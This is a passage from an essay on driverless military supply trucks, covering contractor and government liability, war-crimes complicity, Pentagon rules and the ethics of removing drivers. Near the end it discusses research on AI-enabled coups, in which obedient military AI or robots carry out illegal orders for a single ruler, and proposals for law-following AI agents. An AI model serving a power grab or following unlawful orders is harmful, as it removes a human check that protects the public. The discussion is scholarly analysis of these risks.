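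The manufacturer's defence depends on who chose the software setting. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract required that design. The Court held that a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers it knew of. The defence generally does not apply to stock products or to alleged defects that the specifications do not cover.

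If the Army only asked for trucks that stop for obstacles, and the company decided which detections to ignore, the family could sue the company over that decision. If the Army insisted on the setting after the company had warned that the truck might miss a pedestrian, the company would probably have a complete defence. The Army has decided to stop developing its own system and buy commercial kits, which may help future victims sue because fewer of a kit's features will follow precise Army specifications.

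The warning requirement gives companies a good reason to tell the Army about dangers, but it can leave the family with nobody to sue. The warned official is immune, the company is protected because it warned him, and the government can say that accepting the risk was a policy choice. The Tort Claims Act's discretionary function exception keeps the government immune for such choices.

Even a strong case against a contractor could fail if the military controlled how the convoy moved. In 2009 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit over a KBR fuel truck that had overturned in Iraq and left a soldier with catastrophic brain injuries. The court reasoned that the military had set the convoy's route, speed and spacing, so judging the driver would mean judging military decisions. A manufacturer could make the same argument by blaming the commander's choice of 40 miles an hour. The family would be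 better off focusing on the radar or the software setting, which a court could examine without deciding how fast a convoy should go.

In his dissent in *Hencely*, Justice Samuel Alito warned that such suits would expose commanders to cross-examination and sensitive documents to disclosure. Congress could respond by giving contractors new immunities. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* notes that Congress could also leave the courts to develop the law. A foreign family suing in an American court would need an American lawyer, witnesses from a war zone, and perhaps an expert on the law of the country where the accident happened, since the court might apply that law.

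### What the government would pay

The family could not win a suit against the US government under the Tort Claims Act, because it excludes all claims that arise in a foreign country. Their best option would be the Foreign Claims Act, under which military claims commissions pay for deaths that American forces cause abroad outside combat. A commission can award up to $100,000, and the Army can seek more for a deserving claim. The family may not have to prove that anyone was careless, because the Foreign Claims Act covers harm from the forces' noncombat activities, and the Army has long counted the movement of military vehicles among these.

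If the tanker had killed the man while the convoy was fighting its way out of an ambush, the combat exclusion would probably bar the claim. The family might then get only a condolence payment, made at a commander's discretion. In Iraq and Afghanistan in the 2000s, the usual maximum condolence payment for a death was $2,500, one-fortieth of the ordinary maximum for a claim.

International law also makes a state responsible for its armed forces' wrongful acts, whether a soldier or software was steering. But a traffic accident does not automatically violate that law. The villager's government would normally have to pursue any claim, and a government that depends on American troops may be reluctant to do so.

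### The same accident with a driver at the wheel

| | Driver in the tanker | Nobody in the tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Main suspect, if careless driving caused the death | No driver |
| Lead crew | Answer mainly for their own truck | Answer for the tanker if they had a duty to watch it and time to stop it |
| Convoy commander | Answers for speed and route | Also answers for using the software outside its approved conditions |
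| Approving official | Seldom a suspect, since drivers can compensate for a truck's limits | Answers for neglecting known weaknesses in the software |
| Maintainer | Answers for brakes and steering | Also answers for sensors |
| Manufacturer | Answers for mechanical defects | Also answers for how the truck detects people and brakes |
| US government | May pay a claim if there was no combat | Same |

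With a driver aboard, investigators would begin by asking what he saw and did. He would have had enough road to stop, so a prosecutor could put a simple case to a court-martial. Without a driver, the prosecutor would need documents and experts to show that one of several people had been careless, and might find that each had made a reasonable decision.

If a soldier's negligence caused the death, the family can only claim against the government, but if a company's negligence caused it, they might be able to bring a lawsuit to which the $100,000 limit doesn't apply. Automation may therefore increase the maximum the family could recover while making it less likely that anyone goes to prison for the death. Many families would still prefer the claims commission, which is faster and doesn't require them to prove a software defect.

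A convoy with a monitoring driver in each cab would be the worst arrangement for those drivers. After an accident, the driver would be the obvious suspect, but hours of watching the truck steer itself might have added a second or two to his reaction time. A court-martial would have to decide how much care it could reasonably expect of him. The fairest standard is probably whether he followed his instructions for supervising the software, not whether he reacted as quickly as someone already steering.

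### Fuel for a unit that is committing crimes

Suppose the tanker arrives safely, but the unit it supplies is murdering prisoners and burning villages. Delivering the fuel could be a crime if it helps the unit commit those acts. Courts and legal systems disagree about what the person who delivers it must know or intend.

American military law has the strictest test for accomplices, who must generally share the criminal purpose. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. But another clause covers a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. The International Criminal Court used that clause in 2014 to convict Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, for his part in arming the fighters who massacred villagers at Bogoro.

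Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, sent the Bosnian Serb army ammunition, fuel and spare parts while it was committing atrocities. Trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia sentenced him to 27 years in prison in 2011. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2013, because the aid had supported a general war effort and nobody had shown that he directed it at the crimes. A year later, a different appeals panel at the same tribunal rejected the requirement that aid be directed at the crimes.

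A supply driver ranks far below Perišić or Katanga, and the unit he supplies also needs fuel for lawful purposes such as heating and evacuating the wounded. A driver who has only heard rumours would have trouble showing that the order was patently illegal. His position would be stronger if he had seen bodies on his last delivery and the commander had told him that the fuel was for burning the next village. He would then know that he was being ordered to assist a crime, and obeying could make him an accomplice.

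People could still learn that a unit was committing crimes if its fuel came in a driverless tanker, but the knowledge would be divided among them. The remote operator might see smoke through the camera without knowing who lit the fire. The dispatcher might have an intelligence report about the unit but leave the operator to send the truck. A lawyer at headquarters might have the strongest evidence but no role in the delivery. The soldiers who unload the fuel would know most, but they belong to the unit committing the crimes. A court can convict someone as an accomplice only if that person both contributed to the crime and had the required knowledge, so a headquarters that keeps its intelligence and supply staff apart may protect both from prosecution.

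The best remedy is to give someone a duty to gather the information before the fuel leaves. The United States already does this for aid to foreign forces. Under the Leahy laws, it generally may not assist a foreign security unit if it has credible information that the unit has committed gross violations of human rights. An official checks the unit in advance, so a driver does not have to risk disobeying orders because of what he saw on the road. These laws do not cover supplies for American units, so an army would need a separate rule for those.

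### Reviews that cover an unarmed truck

The Pentagon's best-known rules on military autonomy are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. But the directive excludes "unarmed platforms", however they are operated, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so an ordinary self-steering supply truck is exempt on both grounds.

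The directive would, however, cover a truck with a remotely controlled machine gun, because it applies to armed platforms. The truck might still not need the senior approvals if a person selected every target, since the directive exempts most weapons of that kind. Ukrainian units turn gun robots into supply carriers, which shows how easily the same chassis can change category.

Excluding supply trucks from the weapons directive is mostly sensible, since three of the Pentagon's most senior officials should not have to approve every truck that can park itself. But the exclusion also covers rules for driving through obstacles. Software that keeps a tanker moving through an ambush could kill people in the road, yet the directive would not require anyone to consider that risk. Any setting that lets a truck deliberately hit a person should get its own legal review, whether or not the truck is armed.

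Ordinary safety rules apply to driverless trucks. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's method for system safety, requires a programme to identify hazards, rate the severity and likelihood of each, and have an official with enough authority accept the remaining risk. A hazard that could kill somebody gets the highest severity rating. Even if engineers judge such an accident to be "remote", the risk ranks as "serious", and someone above the programme manager must accept it. If they judge it to be "occasional", which is more likely than "remote", a still more senior official must accept it. The process can therefore identify the official who accepted the danger to pedestrians, provided that engineers listed hazards to villagers as well as to the soldiers in the convoy.

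The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also cover systems that aren't weapons. Adopted in 2020 and repeated in the directive, they call for "auditable" methods and for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. An engineer can cite them to argue for a recorder or a stop button, but they don't give a victim's family a right to sue if the Army omits these features.

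### Logs, named approval and authority to stop

Hencely's case would have been much weaker without the Army's investigation, which documented what Fluor was supposed to do and how it fell short. After an accident with a driverless truck, most of that evidence would be in the truck. A useful log would record what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, when the truck braked, which software version and settings it was using, and what appeared on the crew's screen. In the village accident, investigators could use the log to establish whether the misaligned radar or the setting for faint detections caused the death, and so which company the family should sue.

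Logs help only if someone outside the unit can get them. An enemy could learn from a full recording how to stop the trucks, so the Army has a legitimate reason to keep some of it secret. The manufacturer may also call the software proprietary. An independent military investigator should receive a sealed copy soon after any death, and the family should get at least a written account of the cause. The records should also cover decisions made before the trip, because otherwise investigators will know in detail what the operator did but very little about the official who approved the setting two years earlier.

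Approval under the safety standard should therefore come with conditions. An official might approve the tankers for highways at 40 miles an hour but limit them to 20 in villages. A commander who exceeded these limits would have to record his reason. The record would protect him if he was responding to an ambush, but would help a prosecutor if he had no reason. Such limits would also give soldiers a stronger legal basis for objecting. "This truck is not approved for that road" is a better defence than "this trip is too dangerous", especially if the limit is in a regulation the commander cannot waive.

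The same method could protect an operator who stops a truck. An operator who halts a convoy after a lawful order to continue may have disobeyed that order, because a stop button does not by itself give anyone the legal right to press it. The Army could solve this with a general regulation that lets any operator stop a truck to prevent a death and requires an officer to review the reason before the truck moves again. Article 92 requires commanders to obey lawful general regulations too, so a commander who demanded an immediate restart would violate the regulation. American firing ranges provide a precedent by letting anyone who sees an unsafe act call a ceasefire.

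Stopping everyone makes a firing range safer but may not make a convoy safer. The regulation would need an exception for attacks, which commanders would be tempted to overuse. False claims would be easier to detect if commanders had to give their name and say over the recorded channel that the convoy is under attack, which would take a few seconds. The operator should still be able to stop the truck for a person in the road if that would not trap the vehicles behind it.

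## Moral and political arguments about removing the driver

A regulation can give an operator the right to stop a truck without settling whether the army should have removed the driver. Philosophers' arguments about removing soldiers from danger mostly concern armed drones. Some of these arguments are stronger when applied to a truck full of diesel, and others are weaker.

### Unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2010 that armed forces have a duty to use drones instead of piloted warplanes where they can. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the rule behind the argument, which Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. For a fuel run, the argument would go like this:

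1. Anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also be just and must not make the world worse.
2. Driving fuel to an outpost exposes the driver to potentially lethal risk.
3. An empty truck would deliver the fuel just as well, without injustice and without making the world worse.
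4. So a commander with a good goal must send the empty truck.

Strawser limits the duty to military actions that are just, and to cases where the army would not suffer "a significant loss of capability", according to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He also resisted extending the principle to autonomous weapons.

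An unarmed fuel truck looks like the easiest case for the principle, because its job is not to kill anyone. Much of the unease about drones concerns killing from a place of safety. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's answer that drones merely continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", but a driverless tanker does not need that defence.

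The first premise is more controversial than it looks. *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2011) describes traditional military ethics as treating saving soldiers' lives as a concession to military necessity, not an obligation. On that view, a commander may protect his drivers but does not wrong them by sending them out. That seems too harsh. If a commander has a working driverless truck available and sends a 19-year-old driver instead out of habit, he wrongs the soldier, who agreed to face only necessary danger when he enlisted.

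A bigger problem is that the principle sets no limit on what an army must pay to remove a small risk. By the 2009 estimate, each person on an Afghan fuel convoy had about a 1 in 1,150 chance of being killed or injured on a trip. If a tenth of casualties were deaths, the chance of dying was about 1 in 11,500. Removing a crew of two from a truck that makes 100 trips a year would then prevent about 0.017 deaths a year. At $250,000, the price GAO gave for one of the Army's cancelled navigation systems, a driverless system would cost about $14 million per life saved if it lasted one year and $3 million if it lasted five. The army might save more lives by spending the money on armour or on finding bombs.

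Near Kupiansk the same calculation gives a very different result. A supply robot costs about $23,000 and lasts three or four missions. If each mission spares just one soldier a 1 in 100 chance of dying, the army pays roughly $575,000 to $770,000 per life saved. The "other things being equal" condition therefore has to include the price, and the duty to remove the driver is far stronger on some roads than on others.

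The third premise can also fail. A driverless truck that stalls on a narrow road endangers its escorts, whose lives count as much as the driver's under the principle. The last section's example of a tanker that killed a villager shows another way. If the software detects pedestrians later than a driver would, the army has moved a risk from its own soldier to a stranger.

Many ethicists would reject that trade. Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher, writes in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* that on the dominant view among just war theorists, soldiers may have to accept a greater risk themselves to spare civilians a smaller one. Michael Walzer, the best-known modern writer on just war, holds that soldiers must take care to avoid harming civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Both views rule out making a driver safer by putting the villager at greater risk, though neither requires him to risk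 his life when no one benefits.

A truck with nobody aboard need not force that choice. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a piloted aircraft because nobody is aboard, which may help its operators tell civilians from fighters. A driverless tanker could also drive slowly through a village, since no driver's life depends on getting out quickly. At 20 miles an hour, even a lead crew watching on a screen could have stopped in time for the villager. But crewed gun trucks in the same convoy might be in more danger at that speed, so the argument is strongest when nobody is aboard any of the vehicles.

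Removing the driver should also change what the truck may do to people who block its way. *Virtues and Rules in War*, an article on technologies that sharply reduce soldiers' risk, argues generally that an act permissible for a soldier in the middle of a battle may be impermissible for a distant pilot. A driver who believes that the men in the road are about to shoot him may be justified in driving at them. An operator in a bunker cannot claim self-defence, and protecting a load of diesel is a poor reason to run somebody over. The driverless truck should stop and let the men take it unless there are people in the vehicles behind or the cargo is urgently needed to save lives.

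Strawser's principle also supports measures that don't involve robots. If better generators would make a trip unnecessary, sending a convoy puts its escorts at needless risk, even if the supply trucks have no drivers. The principle also doesn't require an army to remove remote operators, since they are already out of danger.

### Riskless war

Paul Kahn, a law professor, gave the best-known argument against fighting without risk in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Kahn argues that because opposing soldiers threaten each other, they may kill each other even if they have personally done nothing wrong. A side that can fight without danger is not threatened by the people it kills, so it loses this justification. It then has to act more like a police force, which may use violence only against particular people who have done something to warrant it.

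Simpson's *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (2015) applies the argument to a "Superpower" whose enhanced soldiers fight an "Underdog" that poses no threat to them. But the threat that justifies killing need not be to the person who kills. An artillery crew beyond the enemy's range can defend infantry under attack, and a drone pilot can defend a village. Olsthoorn adds that war has never required an even contest. In his view, restraint in using violence defines soldiers more than willingness to run risks does.

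Kahn's objection hardly applies to supply trucks. A driver who delivers water is not killing anyone, so he needs no justification for killing. Removing him also does not make the war riskless. Ukraine's ground robots carry food and ammunition to soldiers under attack by Russian drones, and those soldiers' right to fight back does not depend on how their supplies arrive.

The objection is stronger if an army automates everything else as well. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could not match American firepower, but they could bury a bomb under a supply road. If the trucks, escorts and guns were all unmanned, the weaker side would have no soldiers within reach to attack, and Kahn's description would fit. Gartzke suggests in *Blood and Robots* that political actors in that position may look for new ways to do serious harm. They might attack the control stations, or the civilians who load the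 ships.

That would be a reason to protect the loaders, but it would not oblige an army to leave its drivers on the road as easier targets.

### Missions that cost too little

One worry is that unmanned vehicles will make leaders use force more often, including when they should not. Leaders refrain from some uses of force because their own soldiers might die and voters would object, and unmanned vehicles make both less likely.

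McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, writes that remote weapons especially attract democratic leaders whose citizens do not think a war is worth dying for. John Warner said much the same in 2000, but saw it as a reason to buy them. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, writes that this temptation has already led American leaders to relax the rules on drone strikes by presidential decision and without public debate. He may be right, but the American campaign against terrorism changed in many other ways over the same years, so it is hard to know how much the drones contributed.

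The strongest reply is that keeping soldiers in danger to restrain politicians treats them as hostages. No commander could tell a driver's widow that her husband was in the truck so that the president would think twice about going to war. The fear of casualties is also a crude restraint. It can stop a government from preventing a massacre as easily as from starting a foolish war, and nobody has shown that it produces the right number of wars.

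David Cortright, a peace scholar, accepts part of this. In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), he says he objects to drones because they may weaken moral and political limits on using force, not because they keep troops safer. If so, the remedy is to strengthen those limits in other ways, for example by requiring a legislative vote or making the government publish its reasons.

Driverless supply trucks alone are unlikely to decide whether a country goes to war. Resupply accounted for about 10 to 12 percent of the US Army's casualties, so a president worried about casualties would still face about nine-tenths of them if the trucks had no drivers. Driverless trucks are more likely to affect how an army fights once it is at war. If General Zilmer's fuel had arrived in trucks without drivers, he would have had less reason to ask for alternative energy in Anbar, and commanders elsewhere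 would have less reason to close an outpost that is expensive to supply.

Removing drivers can also lead armies to make so many more trips that no soldiers' lives are saved overall, as the break-even calculation for convoys showed. But some trips should become easier to order, including the one that rescued the trapped Ukrainian soldier after six robots had failed. Whether an extra trip is a mistake depends on what it is for and who else it endangers.

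### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do after it has learned from experience. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, its mistakes belong to no one. Robert Sparrow turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2007:

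1. Using a weapon in war is permissible only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot, if they warned that the weapon might choose the wrong target.
3. The commander cannot, because he neither chose the target nor could have predicted it.
4. The machine cannot, because punishing a machine is meaningless.
5. So using a weapon that chooses its own targets is wrong.

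One reply is that the commander took responsibility when he decided to use an unpredictable weapon. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not choose which child it bit. This argument is convincing when the commander knew the danger and had an alternative, but less so when headquarters gave him the trucks and ordered him to use them.

In that case, responsibility could lie with the army, because it chose the system, wrote the rules and benefited from the deliveries. It can explain what happened, compensate the family and take the trucks off the road. But an institution cannot go to prison, and governments have kept much of their immunity from lawsuits, so the family may find this answer unsatisfying even if it is philosophically sound.

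Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the right test is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, not responsibility. By this test, a fall in total deaths is not enough, because the people who face more risk may still have a justified complaint. The test suits supply trucks better than Sparrow's argument does, since trucks do not choose targets and a death on the road is usually an accident.

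Under that test, a villager has a strong complaint if an army automates its tankers to save drivers and makes the village street more dangerous, because he gets none of the benefit and nobody asked him. His complaint is much weaker if the trucks are at least as safe for pedestrians as the ones with drivers were. He might even gain, because a truck without a crew has no frightened soldiers who might open fire when a car comes too close.

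A self-steering truck still makes choices that can kill, as it did in the villager's case, but investigators could trace that death to a mechanic's mistake and a software setting that somebody had chosen. A real responsibility gap would require a more unusual failure. Suppose the truck had learned to recognise people from millions of images and passed every test, but then failed to recognise a woman kneeling beside a bicycle. Nobody would have been careless, and nobody could have predicted that particular mistake.

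Even then, the army could have predicted that its trucks would sometimes fail to detect a person. It might know from testing to expect one death from such failures in every ten million miles, without knowing who would die. The officials who accepted that rate are responsible for accepting it, just as officials who set a speed limit are responsible for their choice. If the rate was as low as they could reasonably make it, the death may be a blameless accident, like that of a child who runs out in front of a careful driver. A death for which no one is to blame does not by itself show that a machine has let someone escape blame.

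There is still a moral loss when a driverless truck kills someone and drives on without anyone noticing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, warned that technology could put a fighter so far from his victims that they no longer existed for him. Olsthoorn cites the researcher Peter Lee, who found that British drone crews may be less detached than the crew of a low-flying jet. For a truck, whether someone is watching through the camera probably matters more than the distance. An operator who watches the road will know that he has killed somebody, but the staff of a fully autonomous convoy may find out only if someone reads the log.

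### Refusal as a check on rulers

One argument for keeping people in military jobs is that they make it harder for a leader to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation focused on advanced AI, argues that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Those people sometimes refuse unethical or illegal orders, and rulers have to take that into account. If AI systems that obey a single leader can replace them, that leader can seize power without persuading many people to help.

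They were writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. Armies would face pressure to make such systems follow the law, so they don't assume the systems would be loyal to one person by default. They worry more about a rushed purchase during a crisis. In one of their scenarios, officials train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

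A supply truck needs little intelligence to follow orders. An ordinary self-steering truck will carry fuel to soldiers surrounding a parliament just as it would to soldiers defending a border, because it cannot distinguish between them. But it cannot arrest anyone, so a ruler would still need people to do that. The value of such a truck to him depends on how many people he would need without it.

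A hypothetical supply service needs 600 drivers, 300 loaders and 100 dispatchers and mechanics. A ruler who orders something plainly unlawful can find only 100 people willing to help, each of whom can do any of the jobs. With drivers in the trucks, they can make a tenth of the usual deliveries. With driverless trucks, the service needs only 400 people, so the same 100 can make a quarter of the deliveries. If machines do the loading too, the 100 can make them all.

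Replacing drivers would remove a restraint on long campaigns, but probably not much of one on a quick coup. Even a tenth of the usual deliveries may be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening, and those battalions would start with fuel in their tanks. Reluctant drivers would be a much greater obstacle to months of repression or an unlawful war, because the ruler would need most of the trucks to run nearly every day.

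Remote driving removes less of that restraint, because a ruler still needs a willing operator for every vehicle, at least until one operator can oversee many.

Automation would also give new people the power to stop deliveries. A company that runs the satellite network could cut the trucks off, an engineer with the right passwords could disable a whole fleet, and hackers might do the same. These people could stop an unlawful operation far more effectively than one driver could, but they could also stop a lawful one. A company's owner would be making a decision that used to require the agreement of hundreds of soldiers.

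Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An army could apply this to supply by dividing its driverless trucks among several commands, each controlling only its own. A ruler would then need the cooperation of several commanders, which is a better safeguard than needing only one but a much weaker one than needing 600 drivers.

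### Machines that decline illegal orders

Another way to keep the restraint is to build some of it into the machines. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve the people they work for loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman", and argue that a government that replaced its officials with henchmen would be more prone to tyranny. Human officials who break the law may go to prison or be sued. Those penalties don't deter a henchman, which obeys the law mainly when disobedience might get its boss into trouble.

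In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. He could not sue an AI warden, because it is not a person under the relevant statute, and the state could claim immunity. This is why they want to settle an agent's behaviour in advance instead of relying on penalties afterwards. Under their proposal, the law would disqualify agents from certain government roles unless they could be shown to follow the law.

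Earlier proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents should be entrusted with government power only after someone has verified that they will obey the law even when told not to. Experiments can test whether current systems reliably decline such instructions.

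The proposal would not apply to most supply trucks. O'Keefe and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and software that only drives a tanker does not meet that definition. The planning system that decides where the tankers go might, so the refusal would have to come from that system. It could do better than people in one respect. If it had both the fuel requests and the intelligence reports, it could detect that a unit asking for diesel was burning villages, even when no single driver, operator or lawyer knew enough to object.

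But a dispatcher that refused only illegal orders would have sent the 343rd's trucks to Taji, because the order was probably lawful. Such a dispatcher would preserve only the refusals that military law already protects. To preserve more, an army would need binding limits on where its trucks may go, which would give the dispatcher a legal reason to decline orders that exceed them.

Rulers could also get around the restriction by changing the law, feeding the dispatcher false reports, or ordering engineers to remove it. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications persuasive enough for their military systems to accept. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what the law is, and whichever reading the machine followed would help one side. A sceptic could add that an army willing to build a machine that disobeys its commander in chief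 probably isn't one to worry about.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out the simpler alternative of banning or severely limiting government use of AI agents, but they think it would sacrifice real benefits and might not survive competition with other countries. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) says the central innovation of law-following AI is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, but questions whether it is technically feasible. More than forty scholars met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), though the institute warns that individual participants may disagree with much of its summary. Armies should not yet rely on law-following AI to replace people.

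### The case against refusal

These arguments assume that refusal is worth keeping, but a soldier waiting for ammunition may not agree. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) writes that some wars are projects "whose terrible success all should earnestly hope for". In those wars, he argues, we should hope that legitimate commanders have what they need, including obedience from soldiers who disagree about whether the war is just. A country repelling an invasion cannot debate every delivery, and driverless trucks are an advantage if a driver's refusal might leave soldiers in a trench without water.

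The same truck can also supply an army fighting an unjust war. Nobody can build one that can be used only for just causes, and a ruler planning an unlawful campaign will insist that it is self-defence. This is a serious worry in a country with weak courts and an ambitious president, but it is a poor reason to make Ukrainian soldiers carry water through a drone-filled kill zone, where one of them may die that week without a robot to do the job.

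Refusal also shifts danger onto comrades, as happened to the Montana guardsmen who drove to Taji. A driver may be entirely justified in refusing a suicidal trip, but somebody else may then have to make it. If the trip is worth making, a driverless truck spares them both.

Some people also have less chance to refuse than others. A contractor can quit, while a soldier or sailor may go to prison for refusing, as the Black sailors at Port Chicago did. A safeguard that depends on the courage of the people with the least power is unfair to them and often fails.

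Refusal can also undermine the law. Drivers who support a coup can withhold fuel from the troops sent to stop it, and those who despise an ethnic minority can decline to supply the unit that protects it. Forethought's argument needs only the claim that seizing power is harder when many people must agree to it. That is plausible, but needing many people's agreement also makes it harder to defend a government against a coup.

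The recorded supply cases offer little evidence that refusal restrains rulers. The soldiers at Tallil were not objecting to the war, and the sailors at Port Chicago wanted safer work. The dockworkers at Fos-sur-Mer did object to what the cargo was for, but they were civilians in another country. A ruler who expects his drivers to refuse may never give the order, so the best evidence might leave no record. The argument therefore rests mainly on how power works in general rather than on what truck drivers have done.

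An army could use robots for the last mile to the front and keep a large number of people in charge of the fuel supply at home. A small robot that carries 200 kg to a trench saves lives where a driver's refusal would do the most harm, and it would be of little use in a coup. Automating the heavy trucks and fuel depots at home would save few lives, because their crews face little enemy fire in peacetime, and a ruler who turned the army on his own country would need those trucks and depots most. The army would have to pay for drivers it could otherwise do without, and justify the expense to its treasury partly by their ability to refuse orders.

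## Experiments and surveys on obeying, refusing and blaming

Paying for drivers because they might refuse orders makes sense only if enough of them would refuse. Researchers have asked American troops whether they would, and psychologists have tested in laboratories whether people obey orders to hurt someone.

### What American troops say

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops about unlawful orders. UMass Amherst (2025) announced that 80 percent of them understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), reports that 9 percent of the troops said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. The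 80 percent appears to be everyone else, so it may overstate how many understood their legal duty.

Some plainly did understand it. About a quarter wrote in their own words of a duty to disobey orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 26 percent mentioned harming civilians unprompted. But when the researchers asked about particular orders, only between a third and a half said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), an article on a little-known news site, reports that 45 percent called shooting unarmed civilians "obviously unlawful", 43 percent said the same of starving a population, and 37 percent of torturing prisoners. Some troops may have ticked only a few items on a long list, but it is still worrying if more than half left out shooting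 unarmed civilians.

The answers also depended on what the troops had just been thinking about. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69 percent said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding troops that shooting civilians breaks international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. If each version went to about half the sample, chance would very rarely produce a 13-point gap, though the 8-point gap is less certain. An army could easily try putting these questions to remote operators before a shift. But an officer giving the order in person could presumably reverse the effect, given how much a few questions changed the answers.

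Whether troops would actually disobey is a "murkier question", according to Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. People may claim more courage than they have, or they may hide an intention to disobey, since even institutions are nervous about the subject. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* quotes a war college dean who worried in 2020 that taking part in a study of officers' dissent might bring "politically motivated reprisals".

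The survey's scenarios are atrocities, so we can learn little from it about how troops would respond to a dangerous or badly planned fuel run. Its most useful finding for supply work may be how troops said they would disobey. Some would confront their superiors, but others imagined asking questions, creating a diversion, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". Drivers have always had similarly quiet methods, such as claiming that the brakes are faulty. A remote operator could blame a lost radio link, although the log could expose the excuse. When software drives the truck and nobody monitors it, nobody can quietly hold it back once it is on the road.

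A later experiment by Oberfield (2026), reported in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, tested what might make refusal more likely. US servicemembers were divided over how to respond to a president who undermines democracy. A pro-democracy message from members of Congress of both parties made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect. Mark Kelly's video about illegal orders featured only Democrats, so it differed from the bipartisan message that had an effect. The experiment measured servicemembers' stated views and did not observe their conduct.

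Records of troops who tried to leave provide evidence of conduct. In *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis*, Mann-Shafir reports a surge of inquiries about conscientious objection during the American war with Iran in 2026. The Center on Conscience and War, which helps people apply, normally takes on about 50 clients a year. By May it had taken on more than 100 since March, at least eight times its usual rate. Most cited the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on 28 February. The centre's director, Mike Prysner, said the troops he had spoken to were "scared of killing" in a war they didn't believe in, and none were scared of dying in one.

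That is probably not typical, because a conscientious objector has to show a moral objection to war, so a soldier who is only afraid has little reason to call. If it were typical, moving drivers to a bunker would remove less of the motive to refuse than the Tallil case suggests. Callers are also seeking a lawful way to leave, which takes less courage than disobeying an order. Still, calling could affect their careers, so it is better evidence than a survey answer.

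### Distance from the victim and from the commander

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public to act as "teachers" in what they believed was a study of learning. Whenever the "learner" made a mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to give him a stronger electric shock, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake.

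Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most with 40 participants each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) collected the results in *Meta-Milgram*. The table shows how many participants continued to the maximum 450 volts in the versions most relevant to a remote operator.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, silent | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the next room, screaming | 25 of 40 | 63% |
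| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
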